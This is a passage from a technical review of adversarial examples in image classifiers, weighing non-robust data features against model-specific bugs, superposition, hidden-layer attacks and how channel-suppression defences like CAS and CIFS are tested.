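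The relabelling test may also have failed because the second term of the loss adds faint evidence for the original class, which the new network would then learn to connect with the next class. This would help to explain why the network scored well below the 10% expected from guessing. (The argument follows from the loss and is in neither paper.) A replication by Crawford and colleagues avoids this problem by choosing the target class at random, so that evidence for the original class is almost no help in predicting the new label. A network trained on those images reached 11.3% accuracy, about chance, against 62.0% with ordinary adversarial examples, so the perturbations contain almost no learnable signal about the target class.

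Nakkiran also showed that a network can become fragile when the data contain no brittle pattern to learn. His task was to tell all-white images from all-black ones, with a little random noise in every pixel and 10% of the labels flipped. Pixel values run from about −1 to 1, so a test of overall brightness resists L∞ changes of up to 0.9. He trained a ResNet-18 until it fitted 99.9% of its 10,000 training labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 then flipped its answer on almost every test image. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, so the fragility came from memorising the wrong labels.

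### The reply

In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted the counterexample and said they had never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs. They claim that some arise from patterns that help with classification, so fixing bugs will not make the problem go away.

Engstrom and colleagues also saw Nakkiran's result as support. Ilyas and colleagues had trained five architectures on the next-class set, and the architectures that learned more from it were also fooled more often by the original adversarial examples. Nakkiran's adversarial images don't transfer to other models, and models trained on them don't learn to classify ordinary images. Engstrom and colleagues report that these images fall on the same trend line.

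Another part of the reply is less secure. Nakkiran had suggested that PGD leaks some signal about the target class as a side effect. Engstrom and colleagues answered that if the leak were small, the new network would rely mainly on the visible content, whereas theirs had done better on the correct labels than on the shifted ones. In Nakkiran's own L∞ run with ordinary PGD, the network did worse on the correct labels (23.7%) than on the shifted ones (40.4%). The amount of signal PGD adds evidently depends on the budget and the settings.

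### Outside supervised learning

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that a pattern should not count as a feature if it helps only networks trained on labels. They tested non-robust features with three methods that learn from images without labels. Contrastive learning gives similar representations to altered copies of the same image, masked image modelling fills in missing patches, and a diffusion model removes added noise.

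They first altered each training image, within an L2 budget of 0.5, until an ordinary network's hidden representation of it matched that of another image. They then trained an encoder on the altered images with each method, added a linear classifier, and tested it on real images. Relative usefulness is the test accuracy divided by the accuracy the same method reaches when trained on the original images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest relative usefulness across the methods was 0.307 for non-robust features and 0.791 for robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust features scored 0.645 with supervised learning, 0.141 with the diffusion model and 0.074 with contrastive learning.

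The mismatch between training methods goes both ways. Li and colleagues extracted non-robust features from a contrastive encoder, and training on these features gave 60.02% accuracy with contrastive learning but 18.71% with supervised learning. Adversarial examples transferred easily between three architectures trained on labels but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture stayed the same. The researchers conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a training method.

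I think this shows less than the title suggests. A method that never uses the labels gains little from encoding changes too faint to see, because the visible content is far more useful for its own task. Contrastive learning also crops and recolours its images, which may destroy faint patterns. A low score could therefore mean only that these methods ignore the patterns. The patterns could still predict the label, which is all the original definition requires. The result does show a limit to how widely a weakness spreads, though, so a developer may learn little about an encoder trained without labels by attacking a supervised classifier.

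### Scoring a single adversarial example

Relabelling judges a whole set of perturbations at once. Crawford and colleagues wanted a score for each one, and built it on transfer. They train four more copies of the attacked model from different random seeds and average the copies' output probabilities. Write f̃ for this average, x for the original image and x′ for the altered one. The score is

JS_Δ = JS(f̃(x), f̃(x′)) / ρ

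JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance between two lists of probabilities p and q. It is the square root of the mean of D_KL[p ‖ m] and D_KL[q ‖ m], where m is the average of the two lists. The divisor ρ is the average distance between the ensemble's outputs on clean images of the original class and of the class the attack produced. A score near 1 means the ensemble's output changed as much as it would between clean images of the two classes. A score near 0 means the output hardly changed, so the attack probably exploited a quirk of one model. Crawford and colleagues call such cases adversarial bugs.

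Suppose an attack makes a model label a cat as a dog. The ensemble's probability for cat falls from 0.90 on the original image to 0.60 on the altered one, and its probability for dog rises from 0.10 to 0.40.

| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Average of the two outputs, m | 0.75 and 0.25 |
| D_KL from each output to m | 0.072 and 0.054 |
| Mean of the two | 0.063 |
| Square root, the distance | 0.25 |
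| ρ, if clean dogs get 0.10 and 0.90 | 0.61 |
| JS_Δ | 0.41 |

The ensemble still predicts "cat", but its output has moved about two fifths of the usual distance between a cat and a dog. If the probability of "cat" had fallen only to 0.89, the score would be 0.02. Without the square root, the first score would be 0.17 instead of 0.41.

The score assumes that copies of a model trained from different seeds learn much the same patterns. Crawford and colleagues note that this may fail where training runs vary a lot. Copies with the same architecture, training set and labelling errors could also share a weakness that doesn't help predict the labels of new images. JS_Δ would wrongly count that weakness as a feature of the data, and only relabelling tests for this problem directly.

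### The augmentation test

Training usually includes random changes to the images, such as flips, crops, small rotations and shifts in colour. A network learns to ignore these, so a pattern that it treats as a real feature should survive them. Crawford and colleagues made targeted adversarial examples at an L∞ budget of 16/255, applied the same random changes, and ran the attacked model on them again. The model still gave the target label to 95.1% of the ordinary PGD examples, but to only 3.9% of those made with Nakkiran's combined loss. It gave the original label to 85.7% of the latter.

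This test takes the least compute of the three because it needs no extra models. But its result depends on how strong the random changes are, and it works only if training included such changes. The contrast may also be sharper than it would be in practice. The budget was twice the usual one, and the combined loss favours the original class, so a small disturbance could easily return the image to that class.

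### How the mix changes with the budget

The next table shows how many successful adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 scored below 0.10, for an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one. In the cat-and-dog example, a score below 0.10 means the ensemble's probability for "cat" fell by less than about six points. The attack is targeted PGD with 100 steps. Crawford and colleagues trained each ensemble the same way as the model under attack.

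| ε | Ordinary: robust accuracy | Ordinary: successes below 0.10 | Adversarially trained: robust accuracy | Adversarially trained: successes below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | – | – |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | – | – |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 78.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 1.4% | 3.5% |

On both networks, bugs dominate or at least matter at small budgets and almost disappear at large ones. Crawford and colleagues infer that exploiting a bug often takes a smaller change than exploiting a non-robust feature, and that PGD tends to exploit features instead when the budget is large enough.

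The bugs still exist at the larger budgets. At 3/255, roughly 36% of the test set had successful adversarial examples that scored below 0.10 on the ordinary network (the drop from 94.1% clean accuracy, multiplied by the 39.6% share). Those perturbations are also allowed at 8/255, but PGD finds different ones, presumably because it keeps raising its target's probability after the label has changed. The table therefore shows the mix that this attack produces at each budget, and an attack that stopped at its first success could produce a different mix on the same model.

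A second measurement avoids the problem by finding the smallest change that works through shared patterns. Crawford and colleagues computed gradients from the ensemble alone and tested the changes on the model itself. On CIFAR-10, the average L∞ change was 0.013 for the ordinary network and 0.051 for the adversarially trained one. The usual budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) is therefore too small to flip the adversarially trained network's answer this way on a typical image.

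That matters here because the NRF attack and most of LAFEAT's targets involve adversarially trained networks. At 8/255, more than a third of PGD's successes on the CIFAR-10 network had little effect on its sister models. On SVHN the share was only 9.4%, so adversarial training does not always produce a high share. At 5/255 on CIFAR-10, adversarial training left bugs for about 4% of the test set, against 13% for the ordinary network, because far fewer attacks succeeded. The high share on CIFAR-10 therefore does not mean that adversarial training creates bugs.

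*Defense That Attacks* (2025) seems to point the other way. It compared 36 architectures and found that adversarial examples made on adversarially trained models transfer significantly better than those made on ordinary ones. But all the target models in its main comparison are adversarially trained, whereas Crawford and colleagues always tested transfer between models trained the same way. Ordinary adversarial examples may transfer well to ordinary networks but badly to robust ones, so a transfer rate means little unless the target models are specified.

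The strongest evidence for two weaknesses is that one can change without the other. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains a network to keep its loss low when its weights, not its inputs, shift slightly. At 3/255, SAM cut the share of successes below 0.10 from 39.6% to 16.2%. However, the average change needed to exploit shared patterns stayed at 0.013.

### Medical images and unaltered photographs

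Two studies from 2026 examine how widely the idea of non-robust features applies. Mouton and colleagues, who got above-chance accuracy from relabelled medical images, also used adversarial training to make networks rely less on such features. They tested networks trained with and without this method on clean images and on images with added noise, blur, compression and similar damage. The figures are balanced accuracies, which give every class equal weight.

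| Dataset | Test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST (tissue) | clean | 88.55% | 76.08% |
| | damaged | 24.89% | 45.78% |
| OctMNIST (retinal scans) | clean | 82.90% | 72.60% |
| | damaged | 27.72% | 60.90% |

The non-robust patterns seem to help on images like the training set and to fail when the images change, so they are "useful" only on the training distribution. This evidence calls for caution because adversarial training alters more than a network's choice of features, so it may improve accuracy on damaged images in other ways. The relabelling runs also used random target classes, the version in which traces of visible features can leak into the result.

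Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, argue that non-robust patterns can also mislead an ordinary network on unaltered photographs. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Only the adversarially trained network was right on 2,140 images (4.28%), while only the ordinary one was right on 5,002. Across 17 adversarially trained models, the share of images that only the adversarially trained model got right was between 3% and 5%.

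Removing fine detail from the 2,140 images corrected the ordinary network's label for 31.8% of them. Zhang and colleagues then pasted the fine detail from these images onto photographs that both networks had labelled correctly. If the detail contained a pattern for the wrong class that carried over to other images, the photographs should have received the same wrong label. This happened in 0.17% of cases, barely above the 0.1% expected from a random guess among a thousand classes.

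So what misled the network depended on both how the detail fitted the rest of the picture and the network itself. For two different architectures, usually less than 15% of the images in at least one group were in both. Cropping 2% from the edges removed 738 images from the group and added 873 others.

Borderline images would also produce the turnover that Zhang and colleagues describe as a paradox. The ordinary network gets every image in the group wrong by definition, so almost any disturbance can only improve its score there. Two ordinary networks trained from different seeds would also disagree on some images, and measuring how many would show how much of the 4.28% has anything to do with non-robust features. Until that is measured, the study is better evidence for fragile, model-specific errors than for patterns in the data that point away from the correct label.

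### Most attacks, or only some?

The standard case supports the view that non-robust features explain most attacks. When PGD attacks an ordinary network at 8/255, 99.8% of the successful examples noticeably shift other networks' outputs. Ordinary PGD examples also survive random changes, and new networks trained on them learn to classify real images. Engstrom and colleagues hold that adversarial examples from standard methods rely on flipping useful features, and the evidence for this is good.

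The view that attacks exploit quirks of one model has more support at small perturbation budgets and on adversarially trained networks. In these settings, PGD produces many examples that barely affect other models, even without a special loss. With Nakkiran's construction, an attacker can deliberately find perturbations that exploit such quirks for nearly every image, even at a budget of 8/255.

The disagreement is partly about whether a feature can belong to the data alone. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network on images that retained only an adversarially trained network's features, and it became partly robust. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, the new network kept 2.0% accuracy under attack at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained one. Li and colleagues had taken a similar gap as a sign that the data are not the only source of weakness. Yet only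 9.6% of the successful attacks on the new network scored below 0.10, so most of them were not bugs in Crawford and colleagues' sense. The new network was using non-robust features, even though the images were supposed to exclude them. Crawford and colleagues conclude that features depend on how a network processes the input as well as on the dataset. On that account, a "feature of the data" is a pattern that networks trained in a similar way tend to share.

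### Testing a perturbation made through a hidden layer

Nobody appears to have run the relabelling test, JS_Δ or the augmentation test on perturbations from the NRF attack or LAFEAT. Kim and colleagues examined each network's channels only within that network, so the match they found between non-robust channels and adversarial labels could come from features of the data or quirks of the network.

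The nearest evidence comes from Ilyas and colleagues, who also ran their activation-matching experiment with an ordinary network. They gave each altered image the label of the image it was matched to, although the altered images still mostly looked like their starting points. A new network trained on them reached 87.68% accuracy on the real CIFAR-10 test set, and Crawford and colleagues got 81.5%. Pixel changes that steer a hidden layer can therefore contain patterns that predict the label.

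It doesn't follow that the NRF attack's changes do. The experiment matched the whole layer rather than only the channels that tolerate little noise. It also started from images chosen without regard to the label, which allows visible features to leak. For the random-target relabelling set, *Robust Feature Leakage* attributes at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy to this leak.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, added perturbations directly to the hidden activations of CIFAR-10 classifiers and found that they hardly worked on other networks. This is because two networks can compute the same function even when one's activations at some layer are a rotated version of the other's. A change to the pixels then harms both equally, but a change copied from one network's activations to the other's points in an effectively random direction. With 640 activations,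 it would typically have about 3% of its original effect. The NRF attack and LAFEAT change pixels, so this argument does not predict that they will fail to transfer. Testing their transfer requires passing the altered image to the other networks, not the altered activations or the channel mask.

JS_Δ suits these attacks best because it scores each image separately. The tester trains four copies of the model with the same recipe, including adversarial training if the original had it. This takes a lot of compute, but using unrelated models instead would change what the score means. The tester then runs the layer attack with and without its hidden-layer term, on the same images and at the same ε, and scores every success. The images that only the full layer attack breaks are the most informative. On the strongest defences there may be only a dozen or two of these, which is far too few for relabelling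 but enough to inspect one at a time.

Both runs must stop by the same rule, because steps taken after the label changes probably raise JS_Δ. If LAFEAT stopped earlier than PGD, it could appear to exploit more bugs for that reason alone. LAFEAT may exploit fewer bugs than PGD, because it trains its extra classifier on the dataset's labels, which should draw its gradients towards patterns that predict those labels. The result for the NRF attack is harder to predict, because its extra term only reweights gradients that the output-only attack already uses.

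The augmentation test can use the same stored images. Relabelling works poorly with adversarially trained networks, as the control in the original experiment showed, so an ordinary network is a better choice for this test, with next-class labels to control for leakage. The test also needs a second training set, built without the hidden-layer term. If a new network learns equally well from both sets, the hidden layer has added no detectable signal about the data.

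## Are single channels the right unit to attack?

The bottleneck mask assigns each channel of Z entirely to either the robust or the non-robust group, which makes sense only if each channel carries one kind of feature. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) describe a counterexample, channel 1660 in the penultimate layer of an ImageNet ResNet-50, which responds strongly to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. They measured how much each channel in the previous layer contributed to channel 1660 for each class. The two sets of contributions had a cosine similarity of only 0.47, so the two classes activate it through partly different channels.

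If the channel's clock pattern were robust and its cauliflower pattern brittle, neither "robust" nor "non-robust" would describe the whole channel. Kim and colleagues fit a new mask for every image, but this helps only a little. The channel might count as robust on a photograph of a clock, yet an attacker could still raise its activation by adding a faint cauliflower pattern to the photograph.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why a channel can mix features. The first is rotation. Suppose a layer has two channels, with a robust feature along (1, 1) and a non-robust feature along (1, −1). These directions are orthogonal, but raising either channel changes both features equally, so no channel mask can select just one. Changing the axes would fix this. The second reason is superposition, in which a layer has more features than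 dimensions. Some feature directions must then overlap, and no choice of axes gives every feature its own axis.

### Interference

Write the activations as a sum of feature directions v_i, each of length 1 and multiplied by the feature's strength a_i. A later layer reads feature j by projecting the activations onto v_j:

v_j · h = a_j + Σ over i ≠ j of a_i (v_j · v_i)

The sum is interference, and it is usually small because most features are absent from an ordinary image. But an attacker can switch on many weak features at once, with signs chosen so that their contributions add up.

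Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, work this out for a linear bottleneck. The input x becomes h = W_e x, and the logits are z = W_d h. Let w_k be the row of W_d that reads class k. A perturbation δ moves h by W_e δ, so class k's lead over class j changes by

(w_k − w_j)ᵀ W_e δ = δ · W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j)

For a fixed Euclidean length, a dot product is largest when the two vectors are parallel. The best perturbation is therefore

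δ = ε · W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j) / ‖W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j)‖

This is also the gradient of class k's lead, which any output-only attack computes, and it holds for every linear network whether or not its directions overlap. As Shi and colleagues point out, the formula alone can't show that superposition causes the vulnerability. Overlap determines which inputs the attacker changes. If all the directions are orthogonal, and the network reads each class along the same direction it writes it, δ changes only the inputs for classes j and k, whereas with overlap it also changes the other classes' inputs.

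### Three classes in two dimensions

Suppose a network has three inputs, each holding the evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. The network must compress the inputs into two dimensions. It writes and reads class 1 along (1, 0), class 2 along (0, 1) and class 3 along (0.71, −0.71). The directions come from an example by Stevinson and colleagues, but the input is invented.

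To turn class 2 into class 1, the attacker follows w_1 − w_2 = (1, −1). Its dot products with the three directions are 1, −1 and 1.41, so the largest change goes to class 3, which has nothing to do with the decision. With a budget of 0.2 in L2:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Change | +0.10 | −0.10 | +0.14 |
| Evidence after | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
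| Logit before | 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.21 |
| Logit after | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.07 |

Class 2 still has the most evidence, but the network now predicts class 1. With three dimensions and orthogonal directions, the logits would equal the evidence, and the same change would not flip the prediction.

The attack changes this layer's two channels by +0.2 and −0.2. Both carry evidence for class 3, and the attack uses them equally, so neither is "the non-robust channel". Deleting the first would also remove all the information the network has about class 1.

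The arrangement matters as well as the number of dimensions. If class 3 lay along (0.71, 0.71) instead, its dot product with (1, −1) would be zero, so it would not affect this attack, although it could still interfere in others.

### How well the theory predicts attacks

Stevinson and colleagues trained such networks on this kind of task, with several classes per hidden dimension, and attacked them with PGD. The cosine similarity between PGD's perturbation and the formula's was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10, and 0.92 for 90 in 30, compared with zero for random directions.

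I would expect a close match whatever the geometry, because in a linear network the cross-entropy gradient is a weighted average of W_eᵀ(w_i − w_y) over the wrong classes i, which reduces to the formula when one wrong class dominates. The agreement therefore confirms the algebra more than the role of superposition.

In a control with as many dimensions as classes, the learned directions became orthogonal, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. In other runs, which varied the ratio of classes to dimensions, robust accuracy was 87.2% for 10 classes in 5 dimensions but 11.1% for 8 classes in 2, so the number of classes can't explain the drop. But a wider layer also has more capacity, and Shi and colleagues note that nobody has removed the overlap between directions while keeping the width fixed.

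The transfer experiment is the most informative. Networks trained on independent inputs arranged their directions differently across random seeds, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. When inputs occurred in correlated pairs, 33% of attacks transferred. When correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement and transfer reached 98%. Arrangements that differ only by a rotation count as the same, because rotating W_e and the w's together leaves W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j) unchanged.

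### Vision transformers

For real images, Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow linear layer just before the output of vision transformers and computed two profiles for each successful attack. The first is the first-order change the perturbation causes in each class's logit. The second uses only the output weights and is w_c · (w_t − w_s) for each class c, where s is the original class and t is the new one. They then correlated the two profiles over all classes except s and t. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results at an L∞ budget of 2/255. I calculated the last row as the ratio of the two rows above it.

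| Width of the layer | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average overlap of class directions | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Correlation of the two profiles | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Clean accuracy | 57.6% | 78.2% | 87.5% | 89.1% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 11.5% | 12.9% | 13.4% | 13.8% |
| Share of correct answers that survive | 20% | 16% | 15% | 15% |

On CIFAR-100, the correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.34 as the layer widened from 20 to 100. The pattern also appears in ResNet-50, which kept 94.5% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a width of 2, so poor accuracy doesn't explain it. It appears even in transformers without a built-in bottleneck, where stronger weight decay reduced the effective number of dimensions from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

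Part of the correlation comes from geometry. With a width of 2, the activations can move only in a plane. If ten class directions were spread evenly around that plane, a random shift that favoured the new class over the old one would give an average correlation of around 0.6. This estimate is not in the paper. The measured 0.89 is well above it, but random shifts would have been a better baseline than zero.

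The bottom rows are harder to explain with the theory. Widening the layer cut the overlap by four fifths but made the network no harder to fool. Stevinson and colleagues read the flat row as evidence that lost capacity doesn't cause these networks' vulnerability, because accuracy on blurred and noisy images did rise with clean accuracy. But if overlap at the output were the main weakness, removing most of it should have helped. The overlap seems to affect which classes an attack disturbs along the way, while the vulnerability itself seems to come from somewhere else, possibly from superposition in earlier layers, which nobody measured.

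### Changing superposition, and changing robustness

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) makes the bolder claim that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis used a toy network that compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and is trained to reconstruct them. They trained 30 copies, varying how often each feature is present from always to 10% of the time. Rarer features interfere with each other less often, so the network represents more of them.

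They then changed each input by a tenth of the average input length to spoil the reconstruction. When they derived the attacks from the known weights, the damage correlated with the number of features per dimension at about 0.99. Gradient attacks showed the same trend except for one dip, where the network stored features in opposite pairs. Changing the rarity also changes the data, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of superposition. The reverse experiment avoids that problem by keeping the rarity the same. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension, and an ordinary network had about twice the average interference of a robust one.

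A real network has no list of features to count. Gorton and Lewis therefore trained sparse autoencoders on an ImageNet ResNet-18. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rebuilds a layer's activations from a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Each number multiplies a fixed direction, and these directions are candidate features. The more robust the ResNet, the better the autoencoder rebuilt its activations with the same number of active features, which they take as a sign of less superposition. But activations that simply vary less would also be easier to rebuild. (The layer widths in the paper, 256 to 2,048, are those of a ResNet-50, so anyone repeating this should check which network it was.)

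They also counted active features during attacks. In the last stage, the average rose from 126 on clean images to 351 under PGD, but only to 128 under FGSM. Without each attack's success rate, we can't tell whether fooling the network requires the extra features or whether PGD activates them by continuing to perturb the image after the label has changed.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) used a different measure and got a different answer. It counted autoencoder features by computing the exponential of the entropy of their shares of the total activation, so 100 features with equal shares give a count of 100. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, adversarial training cut this count by up to half in the early layers and raised it up to fourfold in the deep ones. In smaller networks, the count tended to rise on easy tasks with plenty of capacity and to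 fall on hard tasks or in narrow networks. Robust networks therefore don't always have less superposition, at least by this measure. The NRF attack operates in the deep layers, where the count rose.

### Which features adversarial training drops

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) used the same toy network to study which features the network drops. Of the 100 features, 30 were "robust", with values up to 6.0, and 70 were "non-robust", with values up to 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four sparsity levels tested. The ordinary network dropped none at the two highest sparsity levels.

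Elimadi concludes that adversarial training discards non-robust features, which leaves fewer to store and so reduces superposition. This order of events is plausible, but the planted features make the result almost inevitable. The attack's budget is a tenth of the average input length, which I estimate at about 0.95 at the highest sparsity. That is nearly five times the largest value a weak feature can take, so the attack can exceed any of them. The loss also squares the errors, which gives a strong feature about 900 times the weight of a weak one. And since the network reconstructs its input, it has no labels for features to predict, so "non-robust" here means faint rather than predictive but brittle. Elimadi acknowledges that the definition is an approximation. The four sparsity levels also come from a range chosen because the adversarially trained network consistently dropped more features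 there.

### Attacking directions

If features are directions, a tester should look for non-robust directions instead of non-robust channels. The easiest directions to get are the rows of the final layer's weight matrix, which are exact and need no extra training. An attack on the logits already backpropagates w_k − w_y, the difference between the rows for classes k and y, to the pixels, so these rows help explain an attack but don't make it stronger.

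Replacing the NRF attack's channel mask with a projection onto chosen directions doesn't help much either. The earlier derivation showed that the added term could only reweight the logits' gradients. That result doesn't depend on the mask selecting whole channels, so it holds for any projection as long as the rest of the network is piecewise linear. To get beyond the logits' gradients, the attacker has to target the activations themselves, for example by maximising d · f_l(x + δ) for a direction d. LAFEAT already does something close to this, since each row of its extra linear classifier is a direction in a hidden layer, chosen because it predicts a label.

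Splitting mixed channels runs into a similar problem. Hesse and colleagues divide a channel into one part per object plus a remainder, without changing the network's output. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) does this without class labels by clustering the inputs that drive each channel. The parts add up to the original channel, so the loss has the same gradient with respect to each of DUNE's parts, and a gradient mask can't separate them. An attacker would have to target their activations instead.

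Sparse autoencoders could supply directions to attack in any layer. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) gives a simple way to rank them, by each feature's average score on attacked images minus its average on clean ones. The paper aims to detect attacks on vision-language models, but a tester could target the highest-ranked features. *Concept-SAE* (2025) compares whole layers by how far FGSM shifts their concept scores, which could help a tester choose which layer to attack.

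The list may not be short or stable. *Line of Sight* (2025) reports that attacks on a vision-language model usually changed hundreds of autoencoder features, and that the features that changed most looked random. Shi and colleagues also describe autoencoders that find different directions when retrained, and some with barely trained directions that score almost as well as fully trained ones. A test should therefore include random directions as a control, along with directions from a second autoencoder.

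Nobody appears to have published a white-box robustness test that attacks autoencoder directions. In their preliminary autoencoder work, Stevinson and colleagues only inspect attacked images. They took images that had all fooled a vision transformer and ran the model's activations through an autoencoder. The model then classified only 1% to 11% of the images correctly, so the reconstruction preserves most of what makes the attack work.

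An older attack uses directions in a hidden layer but doesn't sort them into robust and non-robust. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for one perturbation that fools a network on most images. They took the Jacobian J of a hidden layer, which measures how fast each activation changes with each pixel value, and searched for the δ that makes Jδ largest relative to the size of δ. They used 64 images to build perturbations that changed the predicted label on more than 60% of 50,000 images. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) adds a limit on how many pixels may change.

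This method uses a hidden layer's Jacobian to measure how far pixel changes can move the activations, but it doesn't measure how the later layers respond. The bottleneck's noise test has the opposite limitation. A direction is useful to attack only if pixel changes can move the activations far along it and the later layers respond strongly to that movement.

### A rival to the data account?

Superposition and brittle data can each cause adversarial examples without the other. The earlier toy model with 401 numbers has no superposition, since a classifier can use feature B with a single weighted sum, but a small change to the input still defeats the classifier. In the bottleneck task, the compressed network is easy to fool even though every input is real evidence and no pattern is more brittle than another. Stevinson and colleagues call superposition sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary,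 and say their account complements the others.

This explanation is most useful for understanding why some attacks transfer between networks and others don't. The bottleneck networks shared weaknesses only when correlations in the data forced them into the same arrangement. Otherwise, 95% of attacks failed to transfer, even though networks trained on the same data should share their weaknesses if brittle patterns in the data were the only cause. Differences in arrangement may therefore explain the non-transferable adversarial examples described earlier. The relabelling experiment is harder to explain this way. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations contain overlapping pieces of useful features, which a new network can learn from, but they didn't test this.

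How much superposition matters also depends on the network. A ResNet-18 for ImageNet distinguishes 1,000 classes using 512 dimensions, so its class directions can't all be orthogonal. The WRN-28-10 that Kim and colleagues attacked distinguishes ten classes using 640 averaged channels, so its class directions can all be orthogonal. Any interference that the NRF attack exploits in that network must therefore come from a low effective dimension or from features other than the classes.

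## Testing defences that filter intermediate features

Several defences depend on masking whole channels, though such a mask may be a crude tool for an attacker. These defences try to identify activations that attacks exploit and weaken or correct them before they reach the next layer. Most add a module to an adversarially trained network, so their value is the difference the module makes to the network's robust accuracy. That difference is easy to mismeasure because the module can weaken the attack used to test it.

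### Suppressing channels

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021) counted how often images of one class activate each channel in a network's penultimate layer. Adversarial examples activated the channels more evenly than clean images did, and they activated channels that clean images rarely activate. Adversarial training reduced this difference but did not remove it.

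Their defence, CAS, averages each channel over its positions and feeds the averages to a small auxiliary linear classifier, which has one weight per channel for each class. CAS multiplies every channel by its weight for one class and passes the result to the next layer. That class is the correct label during training and the auxiliary classifier's prediction at test time, when the label is unknown.

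*CIFS* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) replaced the weights with a score for each channel's relevance. A small probe network makes a first prediction from the layer, and CIFS takes the gradient of the probe's two highest logits with respect to each channel. A softmax turns these gradients into non-negative multipliers, so channels that lower both logits are scaled close to zero. CIFS uses the top two classes because the correct one is often second when an attack succeeds. On an adversarially trained ResNet-18 under PGD, the correct class ranked first for 46.6% of images and in the top two for 71.7%.

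Both papers tested their defence with a joint loss, which adds the modules' classification losses to the final output's loss. Bai and colleagues reported that CAS raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 46.50% to 48.88% under 20 steps of PGD. Yan and colleagues then retrained CAS and varied which part of the network the attack targeted. The table gives accuracy under 100 steps of PGD at 8/255. The same network without a module had an accuracy of 44.72%.

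| Target of the attack | CAS | CIFS |
|---|---|---|
| Final output only | 88.24% | 49.94% |
| Output and modules, equal weight | 56.02% | 48.74% |
| Output and modules, double weight on the modules | 50.62% | 48.79% |
| Both modules, no output | 46.55% | 48.82% |
| First module only | 43.22% | 52.82% |
| Second module only | 87.72% | 50.03% |

CAS had 86.73% accuracy on clean images, so the output-only attack made the network slightly more accurate. Attacking only the first module lowered accuracy by 45 points and left CAS below the undefended network. The joint loss still overstated the robustness of CAS, which appeared almost six points better than no defence even with double weight on the modules. For CIFS, the lowest accuracy at any weighting was 48.70%, only 1.24 points below the output-only result.

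### Why the output can mislead the attacker

An example invented for this report shows how CAS can send an output-only attack in the wrong direction. Suppose a layer has two channels, and both the auxiliary classifier and the final layer give them weights of 1 and −1 for class A, and −1 and 1 for class B. The correct class is A, and the attacker can move each channel by up to 0.15.

| | No attack | Attack on the output | Attack on the auxiliary classifier |
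|---|---|---|---|
| Channels | 1.00, 0.80 | 0.85, 0.65 | 0.85, 0.95 |
| Auxiliary logits, A and B | 0.20, −0.20 | 0.20, −0.20 | −0.10, 0.10 |
| Channels after weighting | 1.00, −0.80 | 0.85, −0.65 | −0.85, 0.95 |
| Final logits, A and B | 1.80, −1.80 | 1.50, −1.50 | −1.80, 1.80 |

While the auxiliary classifier predicts A, the two minus signs on the second channel cancel, so both channels seem to support A. An attacker following the output's gradient therefore lowers both, which never changes the auxiliary prediction that determines the result. Raising the second channel does change that prediction, but the gradient has the wrong sign for that channel. It can't include the effect of switching classes because the choice of class changes discontinuously.

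CIFS also has a jump, because with a linear probe its multipliers change only when a different pair of classes scores highest. But the multipliers are never negative, so they can't reverse a channel's sign, which may be why CIFS has a much smaller gap.

A stronger output-only attack might have exposed the weakness of CAS without using its modules. Yan and colleagues also ran AutoAttack's APGD and Square Attack on 2,000 images, apparently with the released settings, which use only the final scores. CAS had 42.70% accuracy, about the same as under the attack on its first module, compared with 44.00% for the plain network and 46.20% for CIFS. Similarly, in Bai and colleagues' own results with TRADES training, CAS raised accuracy from 50.90% to 67.17% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, but only from 47.46% to 48.38% under AutoAttack.

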